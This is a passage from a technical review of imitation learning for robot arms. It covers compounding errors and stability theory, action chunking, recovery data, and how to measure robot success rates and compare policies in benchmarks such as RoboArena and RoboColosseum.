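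More demonstrations make these errors smaller but not rarer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner given the exact values, at $n$ random points, of an unknown function that never changes faster than its input. The learner's typical error at a new point shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but in the worst case the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding commands to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding leaves a small error, which can grow too.

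### Stability

Accuracy in continuous motion therefore depends on whether small errors grow or shrink. If a gripper is 1 mm off its path and every step multiplies the deviation by 1.05, it is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$ mm off after 100 steps, or two seconds at fifty steps a second. If every step multiplies the deviation by 0.95 instead, 0.006 mm is left. A policy also makes new errors along the way. If each step adds 0.1 mm in the same direction, these new errors add up to about 260 mm after 100 steps with a factor of 1.05, but level off at 2 mm with a factor of 0.95.

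Stability is the property that the effect of a small disturbance dies away over time. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of it. Take any two runs of the same system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is stable if there are constants $\kappa \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\rVert \;\le\; \kappa\rho^{t}\,\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + \kappa\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{\,t-k}\,\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert .$$

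The first term bounds the effect of a different starting state, and the second bounds the effect of different commands. Both effects shrink by a factor of $\rho$ at each step.

A robot is open-loop stable if deviations die away while it executes a fixed list of commands without feedback. It is closed-loop stable under a given policy if they die away while the policy chooses each command from the current state. A broom balanced on a palm is open-loop unstable because it falls over unless the hand moves to correct its tilt, but a skilled person can make those corrections and so make it closed-loop stable.

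A policy can also make a stable robot unstable. Suppose the gripper's deviation from its intended path follows $x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the command. If $u_t = 0$, the deviation shrinks toward zero. An operator who responds with $u_t = -0.45\,x_t$ halves it at each step, while a learned policy that responds with $u_t = +0.1\,x_t$ makes it grow by 5% a step. If the operator never strayed from the path, $x_t$ is 0 in every recording, so both commands are also 0. The policy then has zero training error, even though a small bump would send the gripper off course.

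Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the learned policy is closed-loop stable on the real robot, its execution error is at most a constant multiple of its training error, however long the task. But ordinary training cannot check this condition, because it depends on how the robot behaves in states the recordings don't cover.

### Exponential error in stable systems

In the one-dimensional example, a policy could leave deviations uncorrected and let the robot's own stability remove them. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this is not always possible. Their main theorem concerns simple policies, meaning those that have no memory, whose average action changes smoothly with the state, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. A regression network that outputs one action per observation usually fits this description.

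They constructed a family of problems in which the robot is stable both open-loop and with the expert in control. From $n$ demonstrations, a suitable method can reach a training error of order $\varepsilon_n$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. But for every method that returns a simple policy, there is a problem in the family on which the expected execution error is at least

$$c\,\min\!\left(1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{M L^2}\right),$$

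where $T$ is the horizon, $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the policy's average action. With a training error of one in a million, and leaving the constants aside, the exponential term reaches 1 after 283 steps, or less than six seconds. Halving the training error postpones this by only 14 steps.

The theorem restricts the kind of policy, not the training method. It covers behaviour cloning, and also inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from recordings, as long as the learner cannot try anything out on the robot. Companion theorems change the assumptions:

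| Problem | Policies covered | Execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Stable open-loop and with the expert | Simple | At least $1.05^T$ times the training error, up to a cap |
| The same | Smooth on average and memoryless, but with randomness that may depend on the state | The same growth, up to a cap that falls more slowly than the training error as data are added |
| Stable only with the expert | Any, including random policies and policies with memory | At least $2^T$ times the training error, up to a cap |
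| Stable with the expert, whose demonstrations spread out in all directions around the path | Smooth and deterministic | Grows at most in proportion to $T$, once the training error is small enough |

The proof of the main theorem uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In a version with numbers filled in, the state has two coordinates, a position $y$ along the demonstrated path and a sideways deviation $x$. Without commands, the systems move like this:

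$$\text{System 1:}\quad x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 0.3\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = -0.3\,x_t + 0.6\,y_t$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x_{t+1} = -0.95\,x_t + 0.3\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.6\,y_t$$

Both systems are stable. In system 1, $x$ would grow on its own, but it pushes $y$ down, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. Each system has its own expert, which removes any sideways deviation in a single step. In the demonstrations, $x$ is always 0, where both experts give the same sideways command, $-0.3\,y_t$.

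An imitator that copies this command cancels the term $0.3\,y_t$, which kept $x$ from growing in system 1. The deviation then follows $x_{t+1} = (1.2 + a)\,x_t$ in system 1 and $x_{t+1} = (a - 0.95)\,x_t$ in system 2, where $a$ is the slope of the imitator's own response to a sideways deviation. For $x$ to shrink, $a$ must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2. No value satisfies both conditions, and the recordings do not show which system is the real one. Even with the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, the deviation grows by 7.5% per step in either system. Sending no command would be safe in both, but then the policy would not be imitating the expert.

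In the full construction, some runs begin with an action that is hard to learn exactly, and the small error in that action is what first pushes the imitator sideways.

More complicated policies can avoid compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with the system $x_{t+1} = \pm r\,x_t + u_t$, where $r$ is greater than 1 and the learner does not know the sign. A smooth policy without memory has one fixed slope near $x = 0$, so it must fail for one of the signs. A policy that alternates between the actions $-r\,x_t$ and $+r\,x_t$ brings the deviation to zero within two steps for either sign. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the last movement.

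They then trained standard methods on the system from their proof and recorded the largest sideways deviation in each rollout, which is always zero for the expert. The deviation compounded severely under regression. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better, and diffusion policies that executed chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Neither diffusion policies nor chunked policies are simple in the theorem's sense, because a diffusion policy's randomness can depend on the state and the later actions in a chunk depend on an earlier observation. Sending random commands or no commands gave larger deviations at first, but these stopped growing and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy. As the regression network trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its rollouts got worse, so validation error was a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

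### Action chunks

The simulation suggests that executing a chunk of several actions without observing the state in between can prevent errors from compounding. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for robots that are open-loop stable. While a chunk runs, the commands do not depend on the current state, so the policy cannot amplify a deviation, and the robot's own stability reduces it. The policy may amplify the remaining deviation when it observes the state again and plans the next chunk, but if the chunk was long enough, the deviation still shrinks overall.

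As a simplified example, suppose each new plan can triple a deviation and the robot shrinks it by 5% per step between plans. A chunk of $\ell$ steps must then satisfy $3 \times 0.95^{\ell} < 1$, which requires $\ell \ge 22$. If the robot shrinks the deviation by 20% per step, five steps are enough. In the theorem, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the policy and the robot. When chunks are at least this long, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon.

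The guarantee also requires the policy to produce chunks that some stable pairing of policy and robot model would generate, although the model need not match the real robot. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure in training that the policy meets this requirement.

One test of the theory used a precision task with a simulated arm from the robomimic benchmark. The demonstrator was a trained network that always gave the same action in the same state, and the policies received the full state instead of images. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they executed slightly longer chunks of actions. The number of actions the network predicted had only a small effect, so the benefit came from executing several actions between observations rather than from learning to predict further ahead. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task in which the body is not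 open-loop stable, chunking severely hurt performance.

Predicting actions in chunks also worked better on other arm benchmarks. On 51 simulated tasks, Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, measured an average success rate of 0.5% for plain behaviour cloning that predicted one action at a time. Six methods that predicted 20 actions at a time averaged between 47.6% and 58.8%. Park and Levine found that single-action policies almost completely failed on their tasks, while policies with chunks of 25 actions worked.

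### Delay and slow reactions

Stability may not be the only reason chunks help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, by Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), compared chunked policies with delayed ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. The comparison used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did, which could not happen if people acted only on what they saw at that moment. On average, delayed policies succeeded at least as often as chunked ones.

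This result is partly compatible with the stability account, because with a delay of ten steps, a deviation has ten steps to die away before any command depends on it. Lazzati and colleagues find that chunks reduce compounding error, but they attribute part of the benefit to two other causes. Chunks can reproduce the delays in human behaviour, and a network that learns to predict actions from observations of many ages behaves like an average of several policies, which makes it more robust. In their simulated and real-world tests, choosing the delay at random at each step matched ordinary chunking.

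Park and Levine also obtained strong performance from single-action policies with random delays, although chunked policies still performed better. A gap remained when they removed the dependence on past events from the demonstrations, so they suspect that both compounding errors and human memory contribute. Human delay cannot fully explain the benefit of chunking, because Zhang and colleagues saw it with a demonstrator that had neither delay nor memory.

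Executing actions in chunks slows the robot's reactions. If a mug begins to slide at 10 cm a second just after the robot has started a half-second chunk, the mug moves 5 cm before the policy can respond. Zhang and colleagues note that chunks beyond the required length bring little further benefit and make this problem worse. If policies perform just as well on a benchmark when they act on observations ten steps old, the benchmark probably contains few events that require a quick reaction. Its results may therefore overstate how well chunking would work in homes where people and objects move.

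### Noise while recording

Chunks do not help a robot that is open-loop unstable, and there the exponential lower bound applies to every method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs. The demonstrations themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple way to do this, in which the computer adds random noise to the expert's commands during recording:

1. The expert observes the state and chooses a command.
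2. The computer adds noise to the command before the robot executes it, and this pushes the robot slightly off course.
3. The recording keeps the expert's original command, without the noise.
4. The expert responds to the new, displaced state, and the recording therefore contains corrections.

Some of the demonstrations are recorded without noise. Noisy runs drift from the expert's normal path, and a policy trained only on them has an error that depends on the noise level. More data does not remove that error.

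This remedy requires the robot to be closed-loop stable with the expert, meaning that the expert recovers from small disturbances. The robot's dynamics and the policies must also be smooth. If half the runs are noisy, the squared trajectory error is then at most on the order of $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared training error on the mixed data, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. This bound grows linearly with $T$ rather than exponentially. The noise does not have to cover every direction equally, because the dynamics that amplify a policy's errors also amplify the noise. The recordings therefore contain the most corrections in the directions where errors would grow fastest.

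On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that shapes the noise to resemble the policy's own errors. Its data was collected in a single round, without running the learned policy. Fairly large noise, about 0.4 on a command scale from −1 to 1, worked well. At that level, performance collapsed when the noisy commands were recorded instead of the expert's original ones. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART.

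The experts in these tests were again trained networks, which respond immediately and consistently. A person steering a jittering arm responds late, so the recorded command may correct a deviation from several steps earlier. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may also be undesirable for very dexterous tasks.

### Recovery from existing demonstrations

Park and Lee (not Park and Levine, who ran the chunking experiments) tried to obtain corrections without recording new data. Their method, PARS, alters the robot's reading of its own joints and gripper in an existing demonstration by a small random amount, as if the arm were slightly out of place. The policy must then predict the next 20 actions. An extra training loss compares only the last ten with the demonstration, so the policy can use the first ten to return to the demonstrated path. The policy also trains as usual on the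 unaltered data.

The usual way of adding noise to a policy's inputs keeps all 20 recorded actions as the target, so the policy learns to ignore the displacement. With PARS, the policy learns where the robot should be ten steps later.

Park and Lee tested both approaches with six kinds of policy on the 51 simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task. The average success rate of a flow policy rose from 58.0% to 66.9% with PARS and to 60.0% with ordinary input noise. PARS raised a diffusion policy's average from 47.6% to 56.0%, while input noise lowered it to 46.2%. With PARS, four of the six kinds of policy moved back towards the demonstrations when the researchers started them from displaced positions. The two diffusion-based kinds still drifted away, but less than they did without PARS.

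These gains are probably somewhat too large. Park and Lee report the best PARS setting for each task, and picking the best of several settings can raise the score by chance. With 50 trials per task, a success rate of about 58% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The policies also received exact numerical descriptions of the scene instead of camera images.

PARS resembles the shifted images that Pomerleau used for ALVINN, because both depend on knowing the right correction. For an arm that is slightly out of place, returning to the path is usually right. But PARS alters only the robot's reading of its own state and leaves the description of the scene unchanged, whereas a real displacement would also move a mug held in the gripper. The altered recordings also don't show what to do after the gripper has knocked a mug over.

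### Why generative policies beat regression

Diffusion policies outperformed regression in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, even though the expert had only one way of doing the task. The usual explanation for the success of generative policies, such as diffusion and flow models, is that they can represent several good actions, as in the sugar-bowl example. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 simulated benchmarks.

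In one comparison, the choice of network architecture mattered more than the choice between flow and regression. Most of the difference between flow and regression policies disappeared when both used the same architectures, which they often had not in earlier comparisons. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that require high precision, such as inserting a part.

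On those precision tasks, the ability to represent several actions does not seem to be the main cause. When Pan and colleagues drew many actions from a flow policy for the same observation, the actions formed a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. This should ruin a policy that chooses between left and right, but success on Tool-Hang, a demanding insertion task, fell only from 80% to 76%. The reason may be that, with high-dimensional observations and few demonstrations, conflicting actions rarely occur for nearly the same observation. A policy trained by regression can then learn to go left from one position and right from another.

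In a further test, they recorded new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a flow policy without randomness, so that each observation had only one right action. Flow still beat regression, 72% to 64%, but the gap shrank to 8 points from 20 with the original human demonstrations (78% to 58%). Variety in the human data may therefore explain a good part of the original gap.

Pan and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would make regression perform as well as flow. Their policy, MIP, runs the network twice. The first pass turns the observation into a draft action. The second takes the observation and 0.9 times the draft, and outputs the final action. In training, the second pass receives a mixture of 90% recorded action and 10% random noise in place of the draft. Both passes learn to output the recorded action by ordinary regression.

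MIP does not learn a distribution over actions, yet it essentially matched flow with two network evaluations instead of nine. On the hardest of four task suites for a fine-tuned VLA, regression succeeded in 78.0% of trials, flow in 81.6% and MIP in 82.2%. MIP needed both the training noise and the second pass. A single pass trained with noise did no better than regression, and two passes without noise did worse.

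All these policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, but they differed at states slightly off the demonstrated path. At those states, Pan and colleagues measured how much of each predicted action could not be expressed as a combination of the expert's actions at neighbouring states. Flow and MIP had less of this component than regression, so their errors more often resembled expert motion. Pan and colleagues do not know why two noisy passes have this effect. They also leave open how much the variety of demonstrations matters when one policy learns many tasks.

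### Arms with tracking controllers

The worst cases in the theory depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. The learner cannot tell the two systems in the main proof apart because the expert never deviates sideways and the learner knows nothing about how the robot moves. Manufacturers know a good deal about how their arms move, and human demonstrators wobble, although their demonstrations may still follow narrow paths. The theorem for unstable robots also requires a state with many coordinates. For a horizon of 20 steps, the proof needs at least 30 coordinates, while a seven-joint arm has 14, a position and a speed for each joint.

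Most learned policies for arms output a target position, and a fast low-level controller drives the joints towards it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the arm and controller together are open-loop stable, because the controller removes small deviations from each target. This stability explains why chunking can succeed on arms and fail on HalfCheetah. It does not make single-action policies safe, because the main lower bound already assumes an open-loop stable robot.

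Whether the controller corrects an error also depends on the form of the command. If the policy commands a fixed position in the room, the controller pulls a displaced arm back to it, but if the policy commands a movement relative to the arm's current position, a 1 mm error stays at 1 mm. In both cases the controller stabilises only the arm, not the objects it handles. A peg that meets the edge of its hole 1 mm off centre may jam, and a mug pushed near its rim may tip over, however well the joints track their targets.

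In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the assumption on twelve simulated arm tasks. At many points in each task, he changed one action by the size of the policy's typical error, replayed the remaining commands unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank, usually over the next 24 steps. At most points, the change in the deviation was too small or too uncertain to classify. At the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and clearly stable points were rare. In human demonstrations, the median rate corresponds to growth over 24 steps of 24% for a task that involves moving a can and about 50% for a more precise assembly task. For comparison, growth of 5% per step would more than triple the deviation over 24 steps.

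Most of the error growth came early, so short measurements can overestimate how far an error would spread in a longer rollout. When Goyal had the policy take a new observation and replan at every step, error growth rarely changed to clear decay.

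## What a success rate shows

Goyal's measurements show how a single error spreads, but an owner can't learn from them how often the mug will reach the cupboard. That requires running the policy many times and counting the successes. Each rollout on a real robot takes minutes of a person's attention and a reset by hand, so developers often rely instead on the validation loss, which is easier to measure. It is the policy's loss on demonstrations kept out of training.

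### Good predictions, failed rollouts

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced the robomimic benchmark, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared choosing a policy by its success rate with choosing it by its validation loss. They trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated arm tasks, saved checkpoints (copies of the network at successive stages of training) and ran each one 50 times. On Square, where the arm places a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of runs, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the rates were 64.0% and 0.7%.

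Picking the best checkpoint raises the score by chance. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 70%, the best score among them would average about 83%. An effect of that size cannot explain a fall from 80.7% to 2.7%.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, made a similar comparison on a real low-cost arm that picks a green ball from among red ones and drops it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and analysed 930 rollouts. More demonstrations lowered the error on held-out recordings and raised the success rate. But among policies of one kind trained on the same recordings, those with lower error did not succeed more often. Diffusion policies had the lowest error of the four kinds and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

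In 96% of that policy's rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. People pause before beginning a demonstration, so the recordings open with frames in which holding still is correct. A policy that always holds still scores well on those frames, and no recording shows an arm failing to move when it should. When Cowling cut the idle frames from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, although the held-out error looked slightly worse.

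Held-out error was a better guide to success in rollouts where the arm started moving than in all rollouts. SmolVLA, a small VLA, and π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, had almost equal errors when trained on 200 demonstrations. When the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Across all rollouts, SmolVLA succeeded in only 38% because it often failed to start, while π0.5 still succeeded in 73%. These results come from one task on one arm, tested in dimmer light than in the recorded demonstrations.

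For diffusion and flow policies, validation loss is also a poor guide to when to stop training. It measures how well the network repairs artificially corrupted actions rather than the quality of the final action. During Cowling's training runs, validation loss rose two- to fivefold while the error of the final actions fell by up to 29%. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a similar case in simulated chess. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the success rate was zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had reached 10%.

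### Five measures of reliability

A success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task under stated rules. Those rules can change the rate considerably. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing checkpoints, counts a rollout as a success if it reaches a successful state at any moment before the time limit. A rollout that puts a mug in a cupboard would pass even if the mug fell out an instant later. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, also requires the robot to release the object or hold a state for some time when the task calls for it.

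Partial completion gives credit for unfinished work. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, a programme of real-world tests, divide each task into $K$ criteria. If the robot meets $s_n$ of them in trial $n$, then over $N$ trials

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{s_n}{K}, \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of fully successful trials}}{N}.$$

In one test, a policy called MolmoAct2 had to close a laptop. It got the lid nearly closed in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only seven. Its progress score was 80% and its success rate was 28%.

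Three other measures apply when a robot works continuously with a person on call: the share of time without human control, the number of interventions per hour, and throughput, the amount of work finished per hour. All five measures can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, two robots each spend eight hours putting mugs away, and a remote operator takes over and finishes the job whenever a robot gets stuck.

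Robot A spends 4.5 minutes on each of 100 mugs, and the operator takes control ten times for three minutes each. Robot B spends 1.75 minutes on each of 240 mugs, and the operator takes control 60 times for one minute each. Each mug involves four steps (reach, grasp, carry and release). When the operator takes control, robot A has finished two of these steps and robot B has finished three.

| Measure | Calculation | Robot A | Robot B |
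|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Mugs put away without help, divided by mugs attempted | 90% | 75% |
| Partial completion | Average share of steps finished without help | 95% | 94% |
| Time without human control | Minutes under the policy's control, divided by 480 | 94% | 88% |
| Interventions per hour | Takeovers, divided by 8 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Throughput | Mugs put away per hour, including those the operator finished | 12.5 | 30 |

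Robot B puts away more than twice as many mugs as robot A, but it works for only 7 minutes between takeovers on average, compared with 45 minutes for robot A. A restaurant with an operator on duty might prefer robot B, while someone who wants to leave the robot alone would prefer robot A. The two robots differ little in partial completion.

None of the five measures includes the time a person spends watching the robot. If the operator has to watch robot A all day to notice ten problems, running without human control 94% of the time saves little labour. A mug left on the table and a mug smashed on the floor also count as the same failure under these measures, so a useful report lists damage separately.

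### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot puts a mug away in twenty trials out of twenty. If each trial fails independently with probability $f$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After twenty trials without a failure, $f_{\max}$ is 13.9%, so a robot with a perfect record could still fail about one time in seven. To show 99.9% reliability, $f_{\max}$ must be 0.1%, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure. At five minutes a trial, that is about 250 hours of testing. If one trial fails, the required total rises to about 4,700.

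Robot studies usually run far fewer trials. Most of Cowling's checkpoints had ten rollouts, for which he gives an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, or roughly one standard error. For five successes in ten rollouts, a 95% interval by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, is 24% to 76%. Nguyen and colleagues ran 25 trials per task and report a perfect result as 100.0% with a standard error of 0.0. The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero whenever every trial succeeds, but 25 successes in 25 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of 11%.

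These limits apply only to conditions like those of the test. Twenty trials in one kitchen provide twenty observations of how the policy performs there, but only one of how it performs in kitchens in general. Estimating reliability across homes depends more on testing in many homes than on repeating the test many times in each.

High reliability is harder to reach on longer tasks. If clearing a table takes ten subtasks, each succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, then the whole job succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$. For the whole job to succeed 95% of the time, each subtask would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

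It is a strong assumption that subtasks fail independently. If a job has ten subtasks that each succeed 95% of the time, the whole job could succeed 95% of the time if all the failures happen on the same few dark evenings, but only 50% if no two failures ever coincide. If the robot notices a failed subtask and can safely make one independent retry, each subtask succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 98%.

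### Comparing two policies fairly

Differences between policies are also hard to detect. Testers need about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one at the usual 5% significance level.

Two policies must be tested under the same conditions for their success rates to be comparable. In a side test by Cowling, the same diffusion checkpoints started moving in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. If a tester had run one policy at noon and another in the evening, the lighting could have determined which scored higher. In another comparison by Cowling, models trained with averaged network weights started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, and models trained without averaging did so in 2 of 20. He had trained the models separately and tested them on different days, and he does not attribute the difference to the averaging.

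A fair comparison therefore runs both policies from matched starting conditions, with the mug, robot, camera and lights in the same places, and chooses at random which policy goes first. Random order prevents a gradual change, such as a loosening gripper, from always favouring the same policy. The tester should also not know which policy is running, because their expectations could affect the score through how they place the objects, when they stop a dangerous rollout and how they judge borderline results.

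Matched pairs also make it possible to stop early, but only with the right test. If a tester checks after every pair and stops at the first "significant" difference, equal policies will produce a false winner far more than 5% of the time. A sequential test controls this error however often the tester looks. A simple version for deciding whether policy B is better than policy A uses only the pairs in which exactly one policy succeeds:

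1. Begin with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.5 when B succeeds and A fails, and by 0.5 when A succeeds and B fails.
3. Stop and declare B better if the score reaches 20.

If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to win each decisive pair, so the score does not rise on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test stops if B wins the first eight decisive pairs, because $1.5^8 \approx 26$. If B wins 80% of the decisive pairs, the test needs about 17 of them on average. The Toyota Research Institute's *Trustworthy Learning under Uncertainty (TLU)* team has published more refined sequential tests, including one for comparing two robot policies (2025) and one for ranking several (2026).

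Comparing overall success rates does not show which conditions cause a policy to fail. The taxonomy by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues separates visual, semantic and behavioural changes, and supports tests that start from a base task and change one factor at a time. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials with the original mug, 17 with a blue mug and 6 with a higher counter, the counter's height is the likely problem. Such tests can miss failures caused by combinations, such as a dark mug in dim light. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, instead varies several conditions together and estimates which are most closely associated with success.

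### RoboArena and RoboColosseum

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares robot policies in blind, matched trials. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same model of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. A central server assigned them two policies without revealing which ones. They ran the two back to back from closely matched starting conditions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, and recorded which they preferred and why.

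To combine such preferences into a ranking, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives every policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that A beats B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

A policy whose ability is 1 higher than another's is expected to win 73% of comparisons between them. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because a task that is too hard for both policies gives little information about which is better.

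RoboArena collected 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. Evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in all, and each policy's average progress across these rollouts determined its place in a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than rankings from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference comes from the same scenes as the comparisons, which probably favours RoboArena's method.

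The policies performed well with new viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They were more reliable at picking up, placing and pushing objects than at using tools, handling cloth or following detailed instructions. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, often because both policies had made equal progress but one had moved more decisively.

RoboColosseum extended the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Nguyen and colleagues tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks they had not been specifically trained for. MolmoAct2 ranked highest among the VLAs in all six task categories but completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks, depending on the category. No system exceeded 13% in any category. The success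 rate was 30.7% on the tasks evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

The same study shows how much the setting matters. For a separate set of tests, Nguyen and colleagues trained each VLA further on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. π0.5 had ranked last of the five VLAs in the open tests on a single research arm. After the extra training, it succeeded in 84.0% of trials on the same arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks even after the extra training, although average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

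Neither project is entirely independent of the developers. Pertsch, a core contributor to RoboArena, also worked at Physical Intelligence, whose π0 models were in the test, and some of the researchers behind RoboColosseum also built MolmoAct2. Blinding reduces the risk of bias in scoring the rollouts, but it does not affect the choice of policies or robots. Evaluators in both projects chose the tasks and may choose harder ones as robots improve, so success rates from different years are not directly comparable.

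### The GRASP tests

The strongest policy in RoboArena was π0-FAST-DROID, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0 model adapted to the arm used there. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025) reports more than 300 trials of this policy at the University of Pennsylvania, using a kitchen and objects that nobody had tuned it for. The testers improvised tasks, moved cameras and looked for difficult cases.

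Average progress was 42.3%, but complete successes were much rarer:

| Type of task | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 38.4% | 24% |
| Pouring | 52.3% | 24% |
| Drawers, doors and lids | 37.8% | 28.5% |
| Folding fabric or paper | 47.0% | 19.4% |

The policy could grasp transparent bottles and pick out a toy fish against a colourful background. But when the testers asked it to close a toy toilet, it never succeeded with the instruction "close the toilet" and always succeeded with "close the white lid of the toilet". It also tended to freeze partway through a task, for example after grasping a drawer handle. GRASP Lab attributes this to the training images, since most of those with a hand on a handle show a stationary robot. This resembles the idle frames in Cowling's recordings, although here the arm stopped in the middle of the task.

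GRASP Lab calls these tests informal "vibe checks", not a rigorous benchmark. The testers sought out difficult cases, so the averages do not estimate how the policy would perform in ordinary use. The averages still show that the top-ranked policy in a comparison can fail most of the time. The testers also took part in RoboArena, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

### How well simulation predicts real performance

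Simulated trials cost little and start from exactly the same conditions every time. Researchers have to run paired real and simulated tests to check whether the results carry over to real robots, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues, because realistic images do not guarantee that they will.

Three statistics are common. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation how well their rankings agree. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which *SimFoundry* (2026) describes, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. With $x_i$ as the real score of policy $i$ and $N$ policies,

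$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |x_i-x_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulation reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the order is reversed and 0 otherwise. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in reality but 10%, 20% and 30% in simulation, both correlations are a perfect 1 and MMRV is a perfect 0. The simulated success rates are nevertheless far too low.

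Recent simulators rank policies well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated picking with 752 real picking tasks from RoboArena and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Fewer real trials were available for opening and closing, and those estimates were less certain. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a neural network generates the simulated video, and the results for eight policies correlated with the RoboArena leaderboard at 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). *DREAM* (2026) reports perfect rankings of three kinds of policy on two tasks, but the policies succeeded less often in its simulation than in reality. Simulation is more useful for choosing between policies than for predicting how often one will fail in a home.

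RoboLab tests policies in simulation on 120 pick-and-place tasks. Many older benchmarks, such as LIBERO, use nearly identical scenes for training and testing. Yang and colleagues instead tested five policies trained only on real-world robot data. When they published the benchmark in April 2026, π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 28.0%. By December 2026, the top score on the leaderboard kept by NVIDIA, which runs the benchmark, was 86.0%, from a system called AMP1. NVIDIA classes AMP1 as an agentic language model, not a VLA, so its score is weak evidence about policies that only imitate. The best VLA, BiMind v0.5, scored 49.2%. NVIDIA also reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's.

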